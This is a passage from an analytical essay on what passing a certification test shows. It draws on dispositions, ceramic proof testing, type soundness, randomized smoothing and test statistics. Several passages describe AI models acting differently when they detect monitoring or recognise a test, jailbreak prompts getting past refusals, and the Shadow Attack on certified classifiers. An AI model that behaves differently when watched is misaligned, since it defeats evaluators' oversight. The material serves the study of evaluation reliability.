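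Lewis's repair doesn't exclude every deceptive product. Suppose a manufacturer builds the probe detector and its power source into a cable and sells them as one unit. The detector is then part of what the cable is like in itself, and the cable keeps it throughout the test. On Lewis's analysis, the cable is disposed to conduct when the electrician's probe touches it, so "would pass" is true of it even in the repaired sense. But the cable isn't disposed to conduct when someone plugs in a lamp, and inferring that disposition from the first requires a linking claim.

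### Masks

A fink adds or removes the property that would produce the response, whereas a *mask* leaves the property in place and blocks its effect. The standard example is a fragile glass in thick packing. If someone struck the parcel, the glass would keep its brittle structure but not break. Most philosophers want to call it fragile anyway, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's repair doesn't obviously allow this, because the glass retains B and the response doesn't occur.

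There are also *mimics*, which produce the response in things that lack the disposition. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, recounts Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird's example of an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached. The pot would break if struck, but nobody would call it fragile.

Lewis thought that masks raised no new problem about dispositions in general. A poison kills if someone swallows it *without the antidote*, and once the stimulus includes that condition, the simple definition of "poison" can explain the survivors without appealing to masks. He suspected that the disagreement was only about book-keeping. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen go further and use the same move to defend the simple conditional analysis. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing.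 Critics reply that this makes fragility depend on the surroundings, although an unpacked duplicate of the glass is plainly fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reply applies to Lewis, who had relied on duplicates himself.

Schlosser proposes asking what would happen if the stimulus acted only through the thing's own causal basis. When we call a glass fragile, he argues, we assume that a blow won't summon a sorcerer to toughen it or give it a protective coating. This would also be a good rule for designing tests, because if running a test can change the result other than through the property being tested, a pass is weak evidence of that property.

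A carrier and a diner can settle the case of the packed glass without resolving the philosophical question. The carrier needs to know whether the parcel survives a drop, and the diner needs to know how the glass behaves once unpacked. Dropping the glass in its packing gives the carrier that information but gives the diner very little. "Would pass" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the conditions, so what Lewis called book-keeping is a large part of a certifier's job. USP specifies conditions when it ties an expiry date to a package and to proper storage.

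David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's analysis suits certification better in one respect, because it allows for degrees. They say a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of fully specified cases. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of those cases. The suitable proportion depends partly on context. The vehicle rule about 18 to 22 inches sets it at 100% within its range, while Tuan and Sanyal's gate for AI agents sets it at 95% of a set of scenarios.

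I think "would pass" divides the certifier's ignorance into manageable parts rather than escaping the dilemma. Once the conditions are fixed, whether a tablet would pass depends on its chemistry, and a chemist can have good evidence about that today. But that evidence has to include more than a pass, which can't by itself reveal a fink or a mask. Even a certifier who knows that an item would pass at any time knows only how it would behave in tests, and it may behave differently in use.

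### Capability as success when the model tries

In an AI model, the equivalent of the tablet's chemistry is poorly understood, and people usually infer what a model can do from how it performs. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask when that inference is sound. They start from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried.

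The running example is Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still be able to tell them apart. But he may sort a whole collection correctly because he has memorised those particular vases, or because the forgeries happen to be more worn. His success is then a coincidence and doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions, such as a way of phrasing the prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This doesn't assume that the model has a will. Their behavioural test for trying is that the output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

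Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. It again answers 57, which is correct, but it would give the same answer for 24 + 34. If the user instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to say 57, but its answer will probably change when the wording does. Answering 57 in these last two cases is not evidence that the model can add.

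The problem also affects real benchmarks. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that the language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using three crude rules. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did much worse on examples designed so that the rules gave wrong answers.

An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin generates many questions, puts them to the model under several sets of conditions, and discards the answers where the model wasn't trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. If the evaluator had to discard most of the answers, the result is less trustworthy. Harding and Sharadin admit that this behavioural test has limits. For tasks such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, and the test can't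 separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. An evaluator may then have to examine the model's internal workings.

The phrase "under at least one set of conditions" matters for certification because a model can have a capability and still fail in use. The Vietnamese bank's agent may reliably find sanctions matches once someone corrects the setting that stripped the accents from names, in which case it had the capability all along. But the bank needed to know what the agent would do with the settings it had. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with abilities specific to a deployment. To test for one, the evaluator holds fixed whatever users can't change and draws the questions from those the model will be asked in that deployment.

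The same point applies in reverse to dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model is certified as unable to write malicious software if it fails every malware task in a test. A model that refuses every request passes, but it hasn't tried, so by Harding and Sharadin's protocol its refusals are not evidence of inability. They mention that "jailbreak" prompts, which users write to get round a model's training, often draw answers from models that normally refuse. The certifier would have to search for the conditions in which the model does best, and could never be quite sure it had found them.

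### Measuring how behaviour varies

A buyer wants to know more than whether a model can do something. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *capabilities*, which concern how behaviour varies with task difficulty, from *propensities*, which concern how it varies with incentives. The paper regards both as dispositions and argues that a single average score measures neither.

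They illustrate this with a cup of tea. Someone who has no theory of heat dips eight makeshift indicators into the tea, including a piece of chocolate, a hand and some tubes of unknown liquids. Five of the eight react, so the person records the tea's temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to score higher, so the figure is somewhat informative, but it depends on which indicators happened to be available, and nobody could use it to predict whether the tea would melt wax. They argue that a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defects.

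In place of the average, they want evaluators to estimate

> p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given the relevant features of the situation, π, and the properties of the system, θ. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs. For arithmetic, v is a correct answer, and π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum requires.

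Two imaginary models show what an average can hide. An evaluator gives each of them equal numbers of problems with one step, two steps and so on up to eight:

| Steps in the problem | Model A: probability of a correct answer | Model B: probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.00 | 0.625 |
| Average over all eight lengths | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Both models have passed any test with a threshold of 60%, but Model A is the better choice for a shop whose sums never need more than three steps, because it would get all of them right. For a firm with seven-step problems, Model B is poor but still better than Model A, which is useless.

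More refined statistics don't automatically solve the problem. In item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, the simplest model gives the probability that system j succeeds on item i as

> exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Voudouris and colleagues object to the way AI researchers usually apply it, which is to estimate both quantities from the same table of successes and failures. An item then counts as difficult just because many systems failed it. This gives no recipe for writing a new item of the same difficulty, and a system's estimated ability can shift when researchers add other systems to the table. Voudouris and colleagues would have evaluators measure difficulty from the task itself, before any system attempts it.

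For propensities, π consists of whatever might incline the system towards the behaviour. In the example, the behaviour v is giving advice that the system's rules forbid. The features to vary are how well the user morally justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation.

That last feature is the AI counterpart of the electrician's probe. A model might give forbidden advice in 1% of the relevant conversations when it detects signs of monitoring and in 20% when it doesn't. If nine in ten test conversations contain such signs, the evaluator will find an average rate of 2.9%. If only one in ten real conversations contains them, the rate in use will be 18.1%, even though the model is the same and the evaluator may have counted perfectly. Reporting the two rates separately would have revealed the problem, but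 evaluators can do this only if they can produce a test that the model doesn't recognise as one.

Voudouris and colleagues also ask evaluators to state which system they have measured. A language model and the same model behind a content filter are different systems, just as a glass and a glass in a protective box are. Harding and Sharadin prefer to treat the bare model as the subject and everything around it as background conditions. Voudouris and colleagues think no choice is right for every purpose, but they want all evaluations to cover the system that people use, and some safety evaluations to examine the bare model more thoroughly. The choice matters for a certificate because a pass that depended on the filter doesn't carry over to a customer who runs the model without it.

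Voudouris and colleagues call their proposal a scaffold rather than a finished method, mainly because nobody yet knows which features belong in π. This gap in knowledge matters most for behaviour too dangerous to test. They suggest measuring harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without loading it until it breaks. Engineers can do this because they know a lot about how stress makes materials fail. For language models, researchers would first have to find features that drive behaviour in both harmless and dangerous tasks.

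## When passing a test does establish the property

A single test can guarantee a minimum lifetime for glass and ceramic items because engineers know enough about how these materials fail. In *proof testing*, the maker loads every item more heavily than its user should, discards those that break and sells the survivors. The certificate is test-defined, since it means only that the item survived the load. Its value to the buyer comes from fracture mechanics, the physics of how cracks grow.

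### Why the survivors last

Ceramics break mainly because cracks already in them grow. Wiederhorn (1974), in *Reliability, Life Prediction and Proof Testing of Ceramics*, explains how a proof test limits the size of those cracks. How close a crack is to running depends on its *stress intensity factor*,

> K = σY√a

where σ is the tensile stress, a is the size of the crack and Y depends on its shape and position. If K reaches a critical value K_IC, a constant of the material, the item breaks at once. An item that survives a proof stress σp therefore contains no crack larger than (K_IC / σpY)². The tester doesn't have to find the cracks, which in most ceramics are under a millimetre long and hard to detect.

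Makers of optical fibre rely on the same reasoning when they pull the whole length of a fibre, usually to a stress of 700 megapascals. According to Glaesemann (2017), in *Optical Fiber Mechanical Reliability*, a fibre survives this only if all its flaws are less than about a thousandth of a millimetre deep.

Small cracks can still grow in service. Water reacts with the strained material at the tip, and the crack creeps forward until it is large enough to break the item at its ordinary load. Experiments show that its speed is roughly AKⁿ, where A and n depend on the material and its surroundings. The proof test limits the crack's starting size and this law gives its speed, so an engineer can calculate the shortest time it could take to become critical. Evans and Wiederhorn (1973), in *Proof Testing of Ceramic Materials*, derived the result, which Ritter, Wiederhorn and colleagues (1980), in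 *Application of Fracture Mechanics in Assuring Against Fatigue Failure of Ceramic Components*, write in a form equivalent to

> t = B σp^(n−2) σa^(−n)

Here t is the minimum lifetime, σa is the constant stress in service, and B = 2 / (A Y² (n−2) K_IC^(n−2)) combines the other constants. The formula assumes that cracks don't grow during the test.

In one of Wiederhorn's examples, a piece of ordinary soda-lime glass must carry 4 MPa in wet surroundings for 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. For this glass n is about 20, and his design diagram calls for a proof stress 2.6 times the service stress, or 10.4 MPa. Those figures put B at about 0.054 MPa²·s. If the maker tests at 12 MPa instead, the formula gives

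> t = 0.054 × 12¹⁸ × 4⁻²⁰ ≈ 1.3 million seconds

or about fifteen days. A test load 15% higher has multiplied the guaranteed lifetime by thirteen. But if the user puts 8 MPa on the same glass, the guaranteed lifetime drops to just over a second, even though the glass has already survived 12.

Evans and Wiederhorn checked the prediction on ground glass. They proof-tested specimens, put the survivors under a steady load in water and timed how long they lasted. Every survivor outlasted the calculated minimum. Hubner (1987), in *Lifetime prediction of ceramic components after proof testing*, reports the same result for an electrical porcelain.

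The space shuttle's windows show how much a proof test can add to ordinary strength statistics. The designers wanted each window to survive a year under 4,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Strength measurements on small glass discs implied that about two in a thousand would fail at that load. Reducing the risk to one in 100,000 meant halving the load. The load then had to be lowered further, to about 700 psi, because a large window has more places for a bad crack than a small disc. Wiederhorn calculated that windows that passed a proof test at about 11,000 psi would all survive the year under the full 4,000 psi. Perhaps one window in ten would break in the test.

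### The conditions on the guarantee

Wiederhorn insists that the maker test every component intended for service. If a window survives the test, the maker can put an upper limit on the size of the cracks in that window only. Type approval therefore can't provide this guarantee, because it rests on one or a few samples. A test that uses up the item, like the chemical analysis of a tablet, can't provide it either.

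The test must also be harsher than use at every point of the item. A turbine rotor has to withstand both its own spin and the pressure of gas on its vanes, so it may need two proof tests. The required proof stress also depends on temperature, so a test that guarantees a part at room temperature does not guarantee it in a furnace. Ritter and colleagues calculate that a piece of alumina, a common industrial ceramic, needs a proof stress of 227 MPa to guarantee that it will last a year at 100 MPa and room temperature. For the same guarantee at 1,100 °C, it would need 1,491 MPa, which no sample would survive.

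Finally, the test must not do hidden damage. *Application of Proof Testing to Brittle Materials at High Temperatures* (Tighe and Wiederhorn, 1981) reprints an experiment on glass microscope slides in which the proof load broke roughly two in five. In air, the survivors were stronger as a group than untested slides when the experimenters removed the load quickly, but weaker when they removed it slowly. Cracks had grown during the test without quite breaking the glass. In liquid nitrogen, where cracks hardly grow, the test worked even with the slower unloading. Wiederhorn describes a similar failure in large porcelain insulators for radio towers. As testers reduced the load, the porcelain slipped in its metal end caps and a large crack spread inside, which an inspector who recorded only whether the insulator broke would have missed.

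Damage after the test also voids the guarantee. The shuttle's designers used triple-pane windows and arranged them so that the surfaces under tension were on the inside, where nobody could scratch them. For optical fibre, *Mechanical Reliability* (Castilone, 2001), a guide from the manufacturer Corning, limits long-term stress to a fifth of the proof stress and predicts zero failures in forty years. But it warns that following the guide is "not a guarantee that the fiber will not fail", because the calculation leaves out damage from handling.

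Even carefully handled fibre may weaken after it passes a proof test, because the test limits only the cracks present that day. Researchers have made tiny dents that left fibre strong enough to pass at 700 MPa, but the dents later cracked and the fibre became weaker than that. Glaesemann replies that hundreds of millions of kilometres of fibre have been installed, with few if any documented failures from this cause. That is good evidence, but it comes from experience with fibre, not from the formula.

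### Sound checkers in software

A program can have infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can try them all. Some software checks still cover every run, because a theorem connects passing the check with how the program behaves. The most familiar is the *type checker*, which works out, before a program runs, what kind of value each expression can produce, such as a number or a piece of text. It rejects a program that might try to divide text by three.

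A checker is *sound* for a property if every program it accepts has that property. In 1978 the computer scientist Robin Milner proved a soundness theorem for a small language and summarized it as "well-typed programs cannot go wrong." The usual proof today shows that a well-typed program can always take its next step without a type error, and that it is still well typed after that step. So no run reaches a type error, however long it lasts.

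Sound checkers reject some good programs as well as bad ones. In the extreme case, a checker that rejected every program would be sound but useless. A typical checker rejects a program that divides a word by three only if 7 is an even number. The division never runs, but the checker examines both branches without working out which one will. A more sophisticated checker could handle this case, but no checker can handle all of them. Suppose someone adds a type error to the end of an arbitrary error-free program. The new program goes wrong exactly when the original finishes, so a checker that was always right could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. Designers of sound checkers therefore have to accept some false alarms, which programmers work around by rewriting their code.

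Soundness has to be proved separately for each language, and even a widely used language can be unsound. In 2016 Nada Amin and Ross Tate published short programs that Java's type checker accepted even though the programs broke the rules it was supposed to enforce. The property can also be much narrower than what the user wants, since a payroll program can be well typed and still pay everyone twice.

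*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets the user choose the property. The user publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer works out from the program exactly what must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. Checking the proof is easy even if finding it was hard. In Necula and Lee's experiments with programs that filter network traffic, the check took one to three milliseconds, after which the filters ran without further safety checks.

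The user doesn't have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program is also safe. The user still relies on the proof checker, on the part that derives the statement, and on the hardware working as the policy's designers assumed. Examining these is a much smaller task than examining every program that arrives.

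### A guaranteed radius around an image

An attacker can often change a neural network's classification of an image by altering the image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Tests against known attacks provide little evidence of how a network will handle new ones, so some researchers try to prove that no alteration up to a given size can change the classification. The best-known method is *randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a rigorous mathematical basis in 2019.

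The method works with any classifier. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each, and lets the classifier label them all. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The "smoothed" classifier then gives whichever label is most common. *RRISE* (2026) states the theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved. If the leading label has a probability pA greater than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every altered image within a distance

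> R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA)

of the original. Φ⁻¹(pA) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share pA of the area to its left. To find the distance between two images, one squares the change in each pixel value, adds the squares and takes the square root. If σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If pA is only 0.6, R shrinks to 0.13.

The theorem holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so no classifier can treat the two batches very differently. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound behind the theorem. After an alteration of size r, the original label has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the example, this bound is 0.91 for an alteration of size 0.5 and 0.63 for size 1. The bound falls to one half at size 1.16, where the guarantee ends.

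Nobody knows pA exactly, so the certifier must estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. *RRISE* estimates that sampling at this rate takes more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 images. Sampling also leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even that chance too high for security-critical uses.

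### What the radius leaves out

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. A company that certifies it and then runs the original network to save time has no guarantee.

A radius of 1.16 also covers only small changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white in a colour image changes three values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.73, which is outside the radius. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A sticker on a road sign or a slight rotation of the picture can easily fall outside the radius.

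The theorem also doesn't make the label correct. If the smoothed classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for every nearby image. Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein exploited this in 2020 with their "Shadow Attack". They made large but smooth changes to images, rather like faint shadows, which people hardly notice. The altered image lay far outside the original's certified radius, and the classifier gave it a wrong label and a certificate of robustness for that label. The theorem remained true, since images close to the altered one did get the same wrong label. But a user who took a large radius as a sign that an image was genuine would have been deceived.

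*Position* (2025) is subtitled "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", and much current work aims to make certificates more useful and reduce the computation they need. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply unless the underlying network was trained on noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the trade-off between accuracy and radius by varying the amount of noise from image to image, and proves that this is valid if the amount stays constant within each certified region. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes certificates that need less computation and whose guarantees hold on average over images instead of for each one. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by using networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. Its certificates are deterministic,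 and the method now works for networks with billions of parameters.

Generative models, which write text or take actions, are harder to certify. Two requests can differ by one word and call for opposite answers, so stability under small changes isn't always desirable. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) write in *Controllable AI* that the ability to control or guarantee the behaviour of such models "remains limited".

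### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would prove things about what an AI system does to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. They would produce it from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
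- a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; and
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and which others can audit.

If nobody can find a full proof, the guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe the range of ways patients' blood sugar responds to insulin and food. The specification might require that blood sugar never fall below a certain level. The verifier would have to show that the system's doses meet this requirement for every response in the range, including responses no trial has recorded.

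Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't support comparable confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The main objection is that the theorem's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the modellers forgot that exercise lowers blood sugar, a patient who went for a run could collapse even though the proof for the insulin pump was flawless. A linking claim is still needed, but it is now the claim that the world model covers whatever can really happen, and no verifier can prove that from inside the model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that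 the threats people most want to exclude involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model and measure in the detail a strong proof would require.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this by saying the model should *over-approximate*, meaning that it should include everything that might happen and some things that can't. A guarantee that holds for all of these also holds for the real world, so the model doesn't have to predict which will happen. The pump's designers don't need to know how a particular patient will respond if they have allowed for every plausible response.

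They also point out that testing relies on assumptions too. A driverless car that covers a million miles without intervention has shown a low failure rate only for the conditions in which it drove. If other drivers learn that such cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, that rate may no longer apply. With a world model, the assumptions are at least written down, so a critic can check whether any are missing.

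This reply works best for systems with a narrow job. Like a sound type checker, a verifier that relies on over-approximation rejects some safe systems, and it rejects more of them as its world model allows more possibilities. A pump may still have a dose that is acceptable under every plausible response. But if the world model for an assistant that answers questions from the public allows that any reader might do anything with any answer, the verifier can approve the assistant only if it never answers. To get a useful assistant approved, the modellers have to rule out some reactions as impossible or very unlikely, and they need evidence about people to do that. Optical fibre engineers also had to rule out new cracks forming after the test, but they had decades of installed cable as evidence.

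Engineers have sometimes managed with less complete models. Amo Alonso and Pavone recall that mid-twentieth-century control engineers made aircraft and chemical plants predictable without fully understanding them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting the system as it ran. The two researchers want to control generative models in a similar way. The world model could then be less complete, provided that someone knows which quantities to measure and can measure them before the harm occurs. Blood sugar is an obvious choice for an insulin pump, but nobody has an equally good candidate for a general assistant.

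Some of the intended uses also require very high assurance. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) cites failure rates of about one per hundred million hours of operation for safety-critical systems, and judges that AI components alone can't currently guarantee such rates.

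## How much a passed test says about behaviour in use

Few certifiers can rely on fracture mechanics or a theorem. For most products, and nearly all AI systems, they have only a record of how the item performed in trials. That record is a sample of the item's behaviour, and certifiers can use statistics to judge how far it supports conclusions about trials nobody ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with the same unknown probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%, so the largest p that a clean record leaves open satisfies

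> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

> p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*: after n clean tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still open | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
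| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

At 95% confidence, passing 1,000 tests without a failure therefore rules out only failure rates above 3,000 in a million uses. The agent may fail much less often, or never, but 1,000 tests can't establish that. The 95% means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least one test. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

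*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, applies the formula to a rule that lets an agent act unattended once a human reviewer has approved ten consecutive actions, the case in the top row of the table. The reviewer would have to approve 598 consecutive actions to bring the limit on the failure rate down to 0.5%. An agent that failed 0.5% of the time would still have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 actions.

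How risk builds up over many uses also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities often divide a task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into milestones, and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculate, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task in deployment stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures rest on a linking claim that the runs don't test, which is that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared states.

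### Driverless cars and aircraft software

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

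That is the easiest case, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. The other rows of the table allow for failures:

| What the cars should demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
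| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

If cars really are 20% better, driving the distance in the last row would have an 80% chance of proving it. Rarer failures take more driving to measure, so the safest cars are the hardest to certify by test-driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving before release to settle the question of deaths.

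In 2016 no known fleet had as many as 100 cars. At the same pace, 2,500 robotaxis, the most Zoox's exemption allows in a year, would cover 275 million miles in six months and 11 billion in about twenty years. But those cars would be carrying passengers, so the regulator would get the evidence only after letting them onto the road.

Software in aircraft raises the same problem in a more extreme form. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is not excessive, because even at that rate a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. The requirement officially excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought it unreasonable to exempt software when every other risk has a numerical limit.

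They calculated what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without failure, if the tester began in complete ignorance of the failure rate. The probability that the program runs for a further t hours is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To get even odds on a billion hours, someone would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that no way of representing ignorance closes a gap of several orders of magnitude, though one can argue about which way is best.

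A tester who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing. But in one of their examples, a tester who wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing. They looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found little. Ceramics makers can overload a part and infer how long it will last under a normal load, but programs fail on particular combinations of inputs, and there is usually no equivalent load to increase. A good record with earlier projects helps only slightly. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation puts the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, far below the confidence an airliner needs.

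AI developers have one advantage here, because they can learn more from each test than whether the model passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful output, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. It then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries in a small set to the riskiest query in a much larger one. Its forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The rule of three can't produce such forecasts, but they need an extra assumption about the shape of the tail of the risk distribution, and they still require test queries that resemble those in use.

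### The agent that scored 0.96

Tuan and Sanyal's gate tolerates some failures, so the rule of three doesn't apply directly, but the same reasoning works. Suppose the gate uses 1,000 independent scenarios. An agent that fails 50 of them scores exactly 0.95 and is Approved. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 6.3%, the rate at which the binomial distribution gives a 5% chance of 50 or fewer failures.

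The bank's agent scored 0.96, so its true failure rate could still be 5.2%. A bank that wanted 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5% would have to require at least 962 passes and a large set of scenarios. Each suite in the pilot contained only 30 scenarios, and an agent can fail one and still be Approved, although its true failure rate might be 15%.

Now take an agent that really passes 94% of such scenarios, so that it falls just short of the standard. It will reach 0.95 by luck about one time in ten. If its vendor may try ten times, with fresh scenarios each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

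> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about two in three. The vendor hasn't improved the agent at all. The Trust Certificate, as its designers define it, has no place to record earlier attempts, so the bank would see only the successful one.

### The share of good agents among the certified

A buyer usually wants to know how likely a certified agent is to be good. That depends on which agents apply as well as on the test. Suppose there are only two kinds of agent, good ones that pass 96% of scenarios and poor ones that pass 94%. In a test of 1,000 scenarios, a good agent is Approved about 95% of the time and a poor one about 10%.

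If 1,000 vendors apply and 100 of their agents are good, about 95 good agents and 90 poor ones receive certificates. Barely half of the certified agents are good. In general, if a share g of the applicants is good, Bayes' theorem gives the share among the certified as

> 0.95g / (0.95g + 0.10(1 − g))

| Good agents among applicants | Among the certified, one attempt each | Among the certified, up to ten attempts each |
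|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 61% |
| 10% | 51% | 15% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% |

Every row uses the same test and threshold. With ten attempts, nearly every good agent passes, but 65% of the poor ones do too, so the certificate does little to distinguish good agents from poor ones.

Buyers can't tell from a list of certified products alone what share of applicants were good, so a scheme could help them by publishing how many applicants fail. For example, if 18.5% pass at the first attempt, a buyer who knows the pass rates for good and bad applicants can calculate that about 10% of the applicants were good.

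### When the bound fails

All these figures depend on the tests being independent and drawn from the conditions of use, the item staying the same, and nobody choosing which attempts to count.

Scenarios generated from regulations, like Tuan and Sanyal's, don't reflect the conditions of use, because every rule gets scenarios however rarely it matters in practice. That is a sensible way to look for faults, but the pass rate isn't an estimate of how often the agent will succeed with customers. Suppose an agent matches plain names perfectly and misses every match on an accented one. If none of the 1,000 test names has an accent, the agent passes every test, and the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3%. At a bank where 60% of the names to be matched have accents, it would miss 60% of the matches. An agent can also behave differently when it recognises a test, or depending on who is watching.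 *Scan the Skill* notes that approvals measure how often an agent fails under review, whereas the operator needs to know how often it fails without review.

Test results are not independent if many of the tests are versions of the same one. A tester might write 50 situations and reword each in 20 ways. If the agent treats all the rewordings alike, the 1,000 results are only as informative as 50, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. An agent's successes in use can also depend on each other. Suppose that in one deployment out of ten, something about the set-up lets an agent succeed at every step of a dangerous task, and that otherwise it succeeds at none. Each step has a success rate of 10%, so assuming independence would put the chance of completing two steps at 1%, when it is actually 10%.

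If the vendor updates the model after the test, the 1,000 results describe an agent that nobody is using.

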